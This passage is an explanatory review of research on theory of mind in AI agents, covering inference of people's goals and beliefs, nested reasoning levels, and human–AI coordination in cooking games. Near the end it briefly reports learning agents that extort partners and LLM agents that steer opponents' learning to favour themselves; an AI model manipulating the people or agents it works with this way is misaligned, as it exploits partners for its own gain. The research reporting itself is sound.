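Here *n* is the number of mental variables and *H* is the entropy of the answers' probabilities, which measures uncertainty. With two possible answers, *H* is 0 if one is certain and 0.693 if both are equally likely. The method accepts its answer once *U* reaches −0.693.

In one story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging a bouquet. The task is to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. The first version of the model includes only her observations and beliefs. These aren't enough to determine whether she noticed the damage, so the model gives each answer 50%, and *U* is −0.733. AutoToM then adds her goal and action. Someone who wants to make a beautiful bouquet wouldn't use roses she knew were damaged, so the probability that she believes they are fresh rises to 97%. *U*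 rises to −0.195, and the method stops.

With two possible answers and three mental variables, AutoToM stops once one answer reaches a probability of only about 67%. The score measures only the method's confidence, so if the language model badly misjudges how likely an action is, AutoToM can settle on the wrong answer without looking at more evidence. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that such misjudgements occur, especially when hypotheses are similar.

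AutoToM often saves computation by starting from the last time step. In another story, Mark has looked in the stove and four kitchen cabinets and is about to open the microwave. If he wants salmon, this action alone makes it 99.8% likely that he thinks there is some in the microwave, so AutoToM can skip the 22 earlier steps.

Across five sets of questions, AutoToM raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 63% to 81%. Choosing the variables by hand gave 83%. AutoToM helped most with questions about people's beliefs about other people's beliefs. GPT-4o alone could nearly always tell where an object really was, but its accuracy fell to 25% when the question nested four people's beliefs. With AutoToM, it answered 55% of those questions correctly.

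Stronger models gain less from AutoToM. On a set of questions about people looking for things in an apartment, GPT-4o chose the right one of two answers only 44% of the time, worse than guessing at random. AutoToM raised this to 76%. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues gave the same questions to the newer GPT-5.2, it scored 65% by itself, 74% in a version that reasons at length before answering, and 77% with AutoToM.

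AutoToM takes a lot of computation. To answer one question, it needed an average of 30 calls to the language model and about 11,300 tokens (the short pieces of text that these models read and write). If it had not removed implausible values in step 3, it would have needed 48 calls and 17,300 tokens. An assistant that used AutoToM to answer one question at each step while helping someone with a 50-step task would make about 1,500 calls.

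### Inverse planning in a robot

A robot can reduce this computation by considering fewer goals. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm and a person take turns building a structure from coloured pieces. Each had a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side. The robot considered four pictures that the person might have. For each one, a language model predicted what the person would do, then compared this with the person's actual moves. The robot updated its estimate of which picture the person had only every second turn. A separate program checked each move the robot planned, because a language model may propose moves that are physically impossible.

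The five people who tried the robot finished in 5.2 steps on average, compared with 6.4 when the robot used the same language model without inferring the person's picture. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance.

The same people also worked with a robot whose policy came from self-play, and four of the five gave up in frustration. In simulation, two of these self-play agents completed the structure every time, in an average of five steps, but a self-play agent paired with a language model failed every time. Two agents controlled by language models succeeded in only six of ten attempts.

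### MindZero

MindZero moves most of the heavy computation into training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained small language models to take a person's observed actions and produce, in a single answer, several possible goals with a probability for each. They didn't give the models people's actual goals. They rewarded a model more if the goals it proposed made the observed actions likely.

If the model proposes goals *g*₁ to *g*ₙ with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, its reward is

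*R* = Σ *q*ᵢ [log P(*actions* | *g*ᵢ) + log P(*g*ᵢ)] − Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ.

The first sum is higher if the model gives most of its probability to goals that explain the actions and were plausible to begin with. The second part is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is higher if the model spreads its probability over several goals.

The cook from the earlier example steps left with probability 0.8 if fetching a dish and 0.2 if fetching an onion, so one step left makes the dish 80% likely. The table shows why the entropy term matters by listing the model's reward for three possible answers after that step.

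| Probability the model gives to the dish | Reward without the entropy term | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| 80% | −1.19 | −0.69 |
| 50% | −1.61 | −0.92 |

The full reward is highest when the model gives the correct answer, 80%. Without the entropy term, the model earns the most reward by claiming to be certain after a single step.

In the gridworld tests, a planner supplied the probabilities in the reward, as in ordinary inverse planning. For household tasks, a much larger language model estimated how likely the actions were and how plausible each goal was. The plausibility estimate guards against goals that include every object in the apartment, which would make almost any action look sensible but which hardly anyone has. However, MindZero may learn the larger model's misconceptions about people.

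### Tests in simulated households

In the household tests, a helper watches a simulated person do a job such as setting the table or loading the dishwasher, and fetches objects that it expects the person to need. It takes all the proposed goals and their probabilities into account. Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured

speedup = (time without help / time with help) − 1,

so a speedup of 19.1% means that a job of 100 steps takes 84. MindZero in this table is a trained version of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and run it.

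| Source of the helper's guesses | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Random goals | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B without training | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
| MindZero | 19.1% |
| MindZero without the judgement of plausibility | 17.0% |
| MindZero with only one goal at a time | 10.3% |
| MindZero without the entropy term | 5.2% |

Removing the entropy term reduced performance the most, because the model assigned too much probability to one goal too early. Allowing only one goal at a time caused a similar problem. When someone has just taken out a plate, they could be about to set the table for two or for four, and a helper that has to pick one may fetch things that nobody needs.

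The test used 16 tasks in two apartments, one of which also supplied training data, according to the paper's appendix. The training helped some small models less than others, and the speedup with Llama-3.2-3B was only 4.3%. That model couldn't produce its answers in the right format, so Zhang, Lu and colleagues first trained it on another model's answers, and it seems to have picked up that model's poor guesses along with the format.

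### Why changing guesses are useless

In the gridworld, a simulated person wanted to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other, and a helper tried to speed this up. Two versions of MindZero sped up the task by 23.0% and 24.5%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash produced no speedup. Their guesses about the person's goal changed constantly, so the helper kept turning round and never picked up an object before the task ended.

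A helper can fail in this way even if its guesses are often correct. Suppose one object is five squares to its left and another is five squares to its right. If its guess alternates between them, it takes one step left, then one step right, and never reaches either. It would do better to choose one at random and stick with it.

Gemini-3-Flash answered 68% of two-choice questions correctly in the same gridworld. This looks like the gap between literal and functional theory of mind, but part of the difference comes from the task, since choosing between two suggested objects is easier than finding the right pair among 28. In the household tests, where the same large models did help, the helper carried its possible goals over from one step to the next, which may have made its behaviour steadier.

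In the gridworld, MindZero's instructions included a hint that the person always picks up the nearer object first. The untrained models didn't get this hint, so it may account for some of MindZero's lead over them.

### Helping real people

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tested the household helper with 12 students, who each completed four tasks in a simulated apartment on a computer.

| Source of the helper's guesses | Average speedup | Range across the four tasks |
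|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without training | 2.6% | −18.5% to 23.7% |
| MindZero | 19.7% | 7.6% to 37.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 23.4% | 7.6% to 38.4% |

The untrained model slowed people down in two of the four tasks, while MindZero sped them up in all four. Its average speedup was close to what it achieved with simulated people, which suggests that training on simulated behaviour also helps with real people.

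The difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.24), although a study of 12 people could also miss a real difference of a few percentage points. Gemini-3-Flash had no special training for the task, so MindZero's main advantage here is that it gets similar results from a model small enough to run on a user's own equipment. MindZero would be harder to use for long tasks, because it has to read a longer history at every step.

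### ToM2Vec

A language model that describes its partner's intentions in words tends to settle on one guess, such as "my partner is going for the onions". *ToM2Vec* instead trains a language model to produce ten vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise what its partner is probably thinking. The idea is that a vector can represent several possibilities at once.

During training, two copies of the model Qwen3-8B play together, and each writes out its reasoning before it acts. As a model reads or writes text, it represents each token internally as a vector. The researchers take the vectors from the beginning and end of the partner's reasoning, and one from the middle of each of eight sections in between. The other model, which can't see this reasoning, has to produce ten matching vectors from its own view of the game. It trains to reduce

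loss = 1 − average cosine similarity,

where cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It gets no reward for soup. When it later plays a game, it first produces its ten vectors, then reasons in words and chooses an action with the vectors in view.

The researchers compared several versions of the model over 30 rounds in each of three Overcooked kitchens: Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring.

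| Version of the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.7 |
| Instructed to think about its partner | 96.4 |
| Trained to predict its partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| Trained to predict its partner's reasoning as vectors | 106.7 |
| Shown its partner's intention and next action | 117.7 |

Knowing exactly what the partner intended raised the agents' score by 23 points per round. Using the vectors gave about half of this increase, and using the words gave about an eighth. Each soup earns 20 points, so the increase from the vectors equals roughly three extra soups every five rounds. Even with perfect information, these agents scored only about half as much as the self-play agents in *OvercookedV2*, although the rules may have differed slightly.

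The model also improved its score with partners that were not used in training. With GPT-5.4, it gained an average of 17.3 points over the untrained model, even though GPT-5.4 is much stronger than its training partner. With the small model Gemma-4, it gained about 8 points. ToM2Vec therefore seems to learn something about partners in general, at least when they are language models.

The researchers also tested whether training improved the model's understanding of its partner or only its play. They stopped games partway and asked the model three kinds of question, each with six possible answers. After training, the model correctly identified its partner's next action 64% of the time, up from 55%. It identified the partner's current aim 62% of the time, up from 53%, and what the partner thought the model itself was doing 52% of the time, up from 42%.

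In another test, the partner started halfway between the onions and the dishes. As it moved towards one, the vectors made reasoning about that item more probable and reasoning about the other less probable, which is how an estimate of the partner's goal should respond to evidence.

The trained model stood out less on false beliefs. In a version of the Sally-Anne test, one cook hid ingredients in cupboards and left, and another moved them. The trained model predicted where the first cook would look 88% of the time, up from 74%. But an untrained model also scored 88% when it reasoned three times and took the majority answer.

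Producing the vectors takes little time, but the rest of the model's reasoning is slow. On the researchers' hardware, each decision took 12.6 seconds, compared with 11.5 without the vectors. If the model reasoned before each of the 400 steps in a round, the round would last about 84 minutes, far too long for a human partner. People also can't read the vectors directly, so a wrong guess is harder to spot than one written in words. All the partners were language models, so it is unclear whether vectors trained on a program's reasoning would match what people think.

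### What users leave unsaid

People don't usually write out their reasoning as they act, so for *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to note their thoughts while using a chatbot. Each person chose two tasks and worked on each for up to ten minutes with one of 20 language models. They noted why they had sent a message or what they thought of a reply, and the chatbot couldn't see these notes. The collection contains 10,174 thoughts from 2,155 conversations.

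In one conversation, a user asked a chatbot for help preparing for a trip. The message looked routine, but the user's notes showed that they were an anxious traveller with little experience of going abroad. The chatbot gave a standard checklist, which the user found too general. They noted that it overlooked the conference they were travelling to, but in their next message they only asked for a more structured breakdown. From the messages alone, a chatbot could easily have concluded that its answer was fine.

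Jin and colleagues found that leading language models had difficulty inferring these thoughts from the conversation. When a model could read the thoughts, its predictions of what users would do next improved by 41.7% compared with using the conversation alone.

Users retried an earlier request in only 2.9% of their messages and built on one in 57%. Jin and colleagues suggest that users rarely needed to rephrase or retry. But the traveller's second message also built on the first, even though the traveller was dissatisfied, so a lack of complaints may be poor evidence that an assistant has understood.

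The notes are an imperfect record of what people think. Participants could leave out anything they hadn't noticed or didn't want to share, and having to explain each message may have made them think more carefully than usual. Participants were also mostly young and well educated, as frequent users of AI tend to be.

An assistant that works with the same person repeatedly can learn some of what they leave unsaid. *ToM-SWE* (2025) describes a coding assistant made of two agents. One writes the code, and the other keeps a lasting record of the user, infers their goals, constraints and preferences, and advises the coding agent. A programmer who has insisted on a certain style of testing might not have to ask for it again.

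In a new test with a simulated user and records of earlier sessions, this assistant completed 59.7% of its tasks, compared with 18.1% for OpenHands, a leading coding agent. The test made past sessions part of the task, which favours an assistant designed to remember its user. The gap would probably be smaller when every instruction is complete. Professional developers also used the assistant in their daily work for three weeks and found it useful 86% of the time. That figure reflects their opinion and doesn't show whether they finished their work sooner or made fewer mistakes.

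## What happens when each agent is modelling the other?

Most of the methods described so far assume that the partner isn't predicting the agent in return. But a person who shares a kitchen with an AI cook usually predicts what the AI will do too. The AI's best action then depends on what the person will do, which depends on what the person expects the AI to do, and so on. This regress has no natural end, so an agent has to stop after some number of steps.

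### Levels of reasoning

One way to keep two agents from modelling each other endlessly is to limit each to a fixed number of reasoning steps. A level-0 agent ignores the other agent's choices. A level-*k* agent assumes that its partner is at level *k* − 1 and chooses the best response.

Two cooks stand on opposite sides of a passage wide enough for only one. If both go, they block each other, and if both wait, nobody gets through. A level-0 cook simply goes. A level-1 cook expects its partner to go, so it waits. A level-2 cook expects its partner to wait, so it goes, and a level-3 cook expects its partner to go, so it waits.

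| | Level 0 (goes) | Level 1 (waits) | Level 2 (goes) | Level 3 (waits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (goes) | Blocked | Success | Blocked | Success |
| Level 1 (waits) | Success | Both wait | Success | Both wait |
| Level 2 (goes) | Blocked | Success | Blocked | Success |
| Level 3 (waits) | Success | Both wait | Success | Both wait |

A pair succeeds only if one cook's level is odd and the other's is even. Deeper reasoning alone doesn't help, since two level-2 cooks get stuck just as two level-0 cooks do. Success also doesn't show that either cook understands the other. A level-3 cook succeeds with a level-0 partner, even though it wrongly assumes that partner is level 2.

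The cooks could avoid the regress with a convention, such as letting whoever carries soup go first, but only if both know it. They could also each toss a coin to decide whether to go. They would succeed half the time, so they would need two attempts on average.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A level-*k* cook is certain of its partner's level and, in this example, can see everything that matters. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) drops both assumptions. It starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard description of an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. The agent gives each possible state a probability, updates the probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. In a POMDP, other agents appear only as noise that sometimes changes the world.

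In an interactive POMDP, the agent's beliefs also cover the other agent. Each possibility is a pair:

(state of the world, model of the other agent).

An agent can model another with something as simple as a table of action counts. It can also attribute beliefs, preferences and rational choices to the other agent, whose beliefs may then include models of the first agent. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of its partner, a level-2 agent about level-1 models, and so on.

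Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which two agents face the same two doors. One door hides a prize worth 10, and the other hides a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. An agent can open a door or, for a penalty of 1, listen for a growl, which seems to come from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the game places the tiger behind a random door again.

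An agent that hears two growls from the left is 97% sure that the tiger is there, so opening the right-hand door is worth 6.7 on average. But if the other agent opened a door between the two growls, only the second growl counts. The probability drops to 85%, and opening the right-hand door would lose 6.5 on average.

The agents can hear doors creak, but not reliably, so it helps each agent to predict when the other is likely to open one. An agent that plans only one turn ahead will open a door once it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is, and it needs to hear two growls from the same side to be that sure. To predict when this will happen, the first agent has to estimate what the other has heard and now believes.

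This takes a lot of computation. For every pair of world state and model of the other agent, the agent has to predict the other's action, work out how the world changed, and update the other's beliefs for each observation it might have made. If the agent considers *M* models at each level, planning at level *l* means solving roughly *M*ˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, it would have to solve about 10 POMDPs at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3, and even one can be very hard to solve.

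In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) reduced the computation needed to track nested beliefs by following only a random sample of them at each level. Their method doesn't reduce the number of policies the agent has to consider when it plans.

More computing power wouldn't remove the problem completely. An agent that reasoned without limit would have to model the other agent's model of itself, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the impossibility of such reasoning to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. An agent that stops at a finite level may fail to predict one that reasons more deeply.

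### Using a network to choose the hypotheses

Random samples waste effort on explanations that were never plausible. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, trained neural networks to propose a few likely hypotheses at each level, which a planner then tests. Each hypothesis receives the weight

*w* = P(*hypothesis*, *observations*) / *q*(*hypothesis* | *observations*),

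where *q* is the probability with which the network proposes it. Dividing by *q* stops the network's favourites from counting twice, once for being proposed often and once for fitting the evidence.

In one test, a simulated agent, Alice, wanted to put two of ten blocks next to each other, and another, Bob, wanted either to help or hinder her. Neither knew the other's goal. An observer had to work out Bob's intention, which meant inferring what Bob thought Alice wanted. If Bob picked up a block that Alice needed, he might be about to bring it to her or take it away.

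Alice had 45 possible goals and Bob had two, which makes 90 combinations. Using only six of them, the method was about as accurate as a calculation that used all 90. The network's guesses about Alice's goal were right only about 17% of the time, but that was enough because it was much better than the 2% expected from chance, and the planner could reject the bad proposals.

The second test involved three cars at a junction, where drivers couldn't see everything but could honk to warn each other. Using 9 of the 72 hypotheses, the method again came close to the results of the full calculation. In one case, it predicted that a driver would honk because that driver had inferred that another hadn't seen them. ToMnet, which Jha, Le and colleagues trained for comparison, never predicted a honk correctly.

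The simulated agents used the same kind of planning that the method assumes, which makes them easier to predict than people. The tests also stopped at level 2. Good proposals reduce *M*, but the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of levels.

### Adapting to a partner's level

An agent can also keep its reasoning shallow and focus on working out how its partner reasons. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first built agents with fixed theory-of-mind levels from 0 to 2 and paired them in several games. The same language model controlled all the agents.

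In the simplest game, two agents each chose A or B for 15 rounds and scored five points whenever they chose differently. Each saw only the other's previous choice, and every game began with a failure. In two grid games, the agents had to reach their own targets without blocking each other. In the last game, they had to deliver a soup in a version of Cramped Room that Mu and colleagues had made fully symmetrical. A failed attempt counted as the maximum time, 30 steps in the grid games and 100 in the soup game. A range means the result depended on which agent played which role.

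| Levels | A or B (points, maximum 75) | First grid (steps) | Second grid (steps) | Kitchen (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28.2–30.0 | 29.9–30.0 | 95.0–99.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.1–8.1 | 43.8–44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 5.9–6.1 | 7.1–7.9 | 48.9–51.0 |

The results follow the same pattern as in the narrow passage. In the first game, two level-1 agents failed in every round because each expected the other to switch after a failure, so neither did. Mu and colleagues conclude that partners should be one level apart. But they tested only levels 0 to 2, so their results fit a looser rule equally well, that one level must be odd and the other even.

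Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent keeps three models of its partner, one at each level. At every step, each model predicts the partner's next action. The agent picks one prediction, responds to it, then checks which models were right. Mu and colleagues tried two ways of picking. "Follow the leader" always uses the model with the fewest mistakes so far. "Hedge" picks a model at random, favouring those with higher weights, and cuts a model's weight by 63% for each mistake.

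In the narrow passage, a partner who goes could be at level 0 or level 2. After one such move, Hedge assigns a probability of 42% to each of these levels and 16% to level 1. The agent doesn't need to tell levels 0 and 2 apart there, because waiting is the right response to both.

With fixed-level partners, both versions of the adaptive agent performed almost as well as an agent that had the right level from the start. In the kitchen, they took between 44 and 58 steps on average. When two adaptive agents played together, their performance depended on how they picked a level. Two that followed the leader scored 0 in the first game because they kept changing their choices in the same way at the same time. Two that used Hedge scored 68 out of 75 because their random choices eventually broke the symmetry.

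The adaptive agent also worked with partners that didn't use language models. Across a mix of partners in the kitchen, it took 48 or 49 steps on average, while the fixed-level agents took 56 to 65. But an agent trained by an older method, in which it practises with a population of partners, also took only 49.

Matching levels matters less when there are more ways to succeed. In a game with three options, where agents scored whenever they chose differently, mismatched pairs earned between 35 and 66 points, and one matched pair earned only 47. Mu and colleagues had also made the language model's choices more random in this test, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the third option.

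*ToM2Vec* tested the adaptive method in the standard kitchens with a smaller language model. The method raised the average score by 4.2 points, about a third as much as ToM2Vec did. Most of the gain came from the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen. The score was slightly lower with the method than without it in Coordination Ring, where cooks meet head-on and matching levels might seem most useful.

### How many levels people use

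None of Mu and colleagues' partners were people. They stopped at level 2 partly because earlier experiments suggest that people rarely go further.

Much of this evidence comes from games like the "beauty contest", in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player expects the others to pick at random and average 50, so picks 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33, so picks 22. Players who reasoned this way without limit would all pick 0. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that real groups typically average between 20 and 35, but get close to 0 if they play repeatedly.

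Camerer and colleagues assume that a person who thinks *k* steps ahead expects the other players to be a mixture of all the lower levels. They found that an average of about 1.5 steps fits data from many games. In their model, that average puts 22% of people at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% higher up. *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games* notes that experiments rarely find levels above 3.

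Expecting a mixture changes how the cooks reason at the passage. If level-0 cooks still go, a level-2 cook now thinks there is a 60% chance that its partner will wait, so it goes. A level-3 cook thinks there is a 59% chance that its partner will go, so it waits. A level-4 cook thinks there is a 51% chance that its partner will go, which is close to even. So in this case, cooks who reason at higher levels are less sure of what to do.

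People can reason more deeply when they get feedback. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) had 553 people play games like rock-paper-scissors against each other or against programs. In one part, 86 people faced programs at levels 0, 1 and 2 for 40 rounds each, without knowing which they were facing. Nearly all adapted to their opponents, and about 80% adapted successfully to all three levels. They won less often as the program's level rose.

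Buergi and colleagues estimated that 79% of people could reason up to level 3. None of the programs required more than that, so the experiment couldn't test whether people can go further. An AI that assigns each person a fixed level would probably be wrong, since most of these players changed level to suit the opponent.

These are mostly competitive games with a few simple choices, and people may reason differently when they work together. *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, by Collins, Wong and colleagues, gives the example of a mentor who wants to help a junior colleague without embarrassing them for needing help. The mentor has to consider what the colleague will think the mentor thinks of them. How people manage this over a long collaboration, with limited time and memory, is still an open question.

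### When both agents are learning

Agents that learn from experience create a further difficulty for each other. If two cooks both enter the passage and get stuck, each may learn that going is a bad idea. Next time both wait, and each may learn that waiting is a bad idea too. Each has learned something that was true of its partner last time, but the partner has since changed.

An agent learning alone usually has a fixed target, because the same action in the same situation has the same chance of success. When two agents learn at once, the best policy for each keeps moving. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, sort the ways of coping into five groups, from the simplest to the most sophisticated:

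- ignore the problem and treat the partner as a fixed part of the surroundings
- forget old observations and rely on recent ones
- prepare for a particular class of partner
- learn a model of the partner and update it
- assume that the partner is also modelling the agent.

These methods help an agent keep up with a partner that changes, but the agent's own actions are one reason the partner changes. If an AI cook always gives way at the passage, the person may learn to go first every time, even when the AI is carrying a finished soup. An agent that considers only the current trip ignores this effect.

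### Taking the partner's learning into account

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, included this effect in the learning rule itself. Their method, LOLA, takes its name from the paper's title. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be their expected rewards. A naive learner changes θ₁ in whichever direction raises *V*₁ fastest, as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to maximise

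*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

its reward after the other agent has taken one learning step, Δθ₂. After an approximation for small steps, the rule becomes

change in θ₁ = δ∇₁*V*₁ + δη(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂.

The symbol ∇₁ means the rate of change with respect to θ₁, ∇₂ means the same for θ₂, and δ and η are step sizes. The first term is the naive rule. The second term multiplies how much the other agent's policy affects this agent's reward by how much this agent can change what the other learns.

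Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players lose 1 point each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Defecting instead of cooperating therefore always raises a player's own score by 1 point and lowers the other's by 2. Because that 1-point gain is the same whatever the other player does, neither can influence what the other learns in a single round, and LOLA's second term is zero.

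When the game is repeated, a player can respond to what the other did. Suppose the first player cooperates with probability *r* if the second cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Each time the second player cooperates, it loses 1 point and gets back an average of 2*r* points in the next round. It learns to defect if *r* is 0.4, because it gets back only 0.8 points, and to cooperate if *r* is 0.6, because it gets back 1.2.

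If the second player cooperates half the time, raising *r* from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the first player's payoff by 0.1 points per round. A naive learner considers only this loss, so it lowers *r*. A LOLA agent also considers the benefit of teaching the other player to cooperate, so it raises *r* if it expects the other player to learn quickly enough.

The table gives the average reward per round.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
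|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Naive learners nearly always ended up defecting. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. As in the narrow passage, another layer of reasoning didn't help. Both players did slightly worse with second-order LOLA, which assumes that the other agent uses LOLA.

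These agents had direct access to the numbers that defined each other's policies, which an AI working with a person would never have. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to estimate these numbers from behaviour. A red and a blue agent collected coins, and each lost two points when the other took a coin of its colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time with full access, and about 60% when they had to estimate each other's policies. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

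LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other's learning without adapting in return.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) produced cooperation without assuming anything about how the other agent learns. Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma in games of 100 rounds. Half of their opponents were other learning agents, and half followed fixed strategies chosen at random. The agents could tell which kind of opponent they faced only from how it played, so they learned to adapt during a game.

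An opponent can extort an agent that adapts by rewarding its cooperation just enough to keep it cooperating, while taking more than an equal share. When Weis and colleagues paired two agents that had learned to extort, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both ended up cooperating. Agents defected if they trained only with another learner, or if they were told at the start whom they were facing. The experiments used small networks and a single game, so they don't show whether the same training would work in a task like cooking.

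Language-model agents can influence each other's learning too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), agents played repeated games and steered their opponents towards outcomes that favoured the steering agent in some games and benefited both players in others.

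## Do models of people make AI a better teammate?

Before an AI cook works with anyone, it can practise with a model of people, which is a program that imitates them. It can also build a model of its partner and update it as they cook together. Most experiments on either use have paired the AI with other programs. Fewer have tested it with real people, and those trials often don't show whether the model was what helped.

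### Practising with an imitation of people

Carroll and colleagues tested whether an agent that had practised with an imitation of people would cooperate better than one trained by self-play. They split their recorded games in half and trained a separate clone on each half. One clone was the practice partner, and the other, the human proxy, took the place of people in the tests. They kept the two separate because an agent might only have learned the quirks of its practice partner.

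The agent learned by trial and error, at first with copies of itself and then increasingly with the clone. The rival agents were trained through self-play or population-based training, in which several agents practise together and altered copies of the best replace the worst.

The rivals scored very well with partners like themselves but far worse with the proxy. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, self-play agents used only the top pot and sometimes stood waiting for its soup while their partner filled the bottom one. The agent that had practised with the clone learned to use both pots and scored much higher with the proxy. An agent that practised with the proxy itself did better still, because the clone didn't behave exactly like the proxy.

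A wrong model caused more trouble for a planning program. When Carroll and colleagues had a planner use the clone to predict its partner but paired it with the proxy, the planner got stuck in loops, even though the proxy was also a clone made from the same kind of data.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each played in all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent that had practised with the clone outscored both of the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, and in some kitchens teams of this agent and a person outscored pairs of people.

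Its lead was smaller than in the tests with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because people adjusted to the self-play agents, which the proxy couldn't do. The clone was also a very poor model of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so practising with it helped less there.

These results support training an agent with an imitation of people, but not having it model its partner during play. The agent's policy was fixed once training ended, so it couldn't adjust its expectations to the person it met. It may not have learned much about people either. A clone acts more erratically than a self-play agent, so its partner encounters a wider range of situations, and that variety alone might explain the benefit. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training should also make an agent more robust but had the same problems as self-play.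 They proposed training a single agent to work in any kitchen, which might force self-play agents to learn conventions that people share.

### Practising with varied programs

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) got better results without training on recordings of people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 agents separately by self-play and saves three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. This gives 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. A new agent then learns a best response to all of them, and because the partners no longer learn, it has to adapt to them.

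In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute rounds with a mix of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more dishes than teams with agents trained by self-play, by practising in a group of agents, or by practising with a model that imitates people. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others. Some said that certain partners seemed to know they had to move around the person, while others got stuck until the person gave way.

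The less skilled practice partners were essential. The table shows the average number of dishes delivered per round when Strouse and colleagues trained the agent with and without the earlier versions of its partners.

| Partner in the test | With earlier versions | Only fully trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

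People stand still much of the time, which fully trained agents rarely do. An agent that has practised only with such agents therefore has little experience of a partner who pauses.

The comparison with the clone was not a strong test of the value of human data, because that clone learned from half of five recorded games per kitchen, while Carroll and colleagues' clone learned from half of about 16. Still, agents trained with this clone did about as well as Carroll and colleagues' agents, scoring higher in three kitchens and lower in two.

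Later work suggests that recordings of people do help if they are used to create many different partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a network that generates new practice partners from examples of play by programs or people. Practicing with these partners improved agents' scores with real people for both kinds of examples, and the best agent used human examples. But when the example programs had never learned to use tomatoes, the generated partners didn't use them either, and the resulting agent cooperated poorly with people.

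### Practising in varied kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran nearly the same experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. Their agent trains only with itself, but in a new kitchen each time. A program creates the kitchens by rearranging the pots, dishes, onions and serving areas, and can produce about 10¹⁷ different layouts.

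A small game shows why this might help. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and score when they stand on different green squares. If the squares never move, a pair trained by self-play can settle on a habit, such as red going up and blue going down. A partner from another pair may have the opposite habit, and then both head for the same square. If the squares and starting positions change every round, a fixed habit no longer works. Agents trained on these changing layouts scored 0.93 with unfamiliar partners, compared with about 0.96 for an agent that always responded perfectly.

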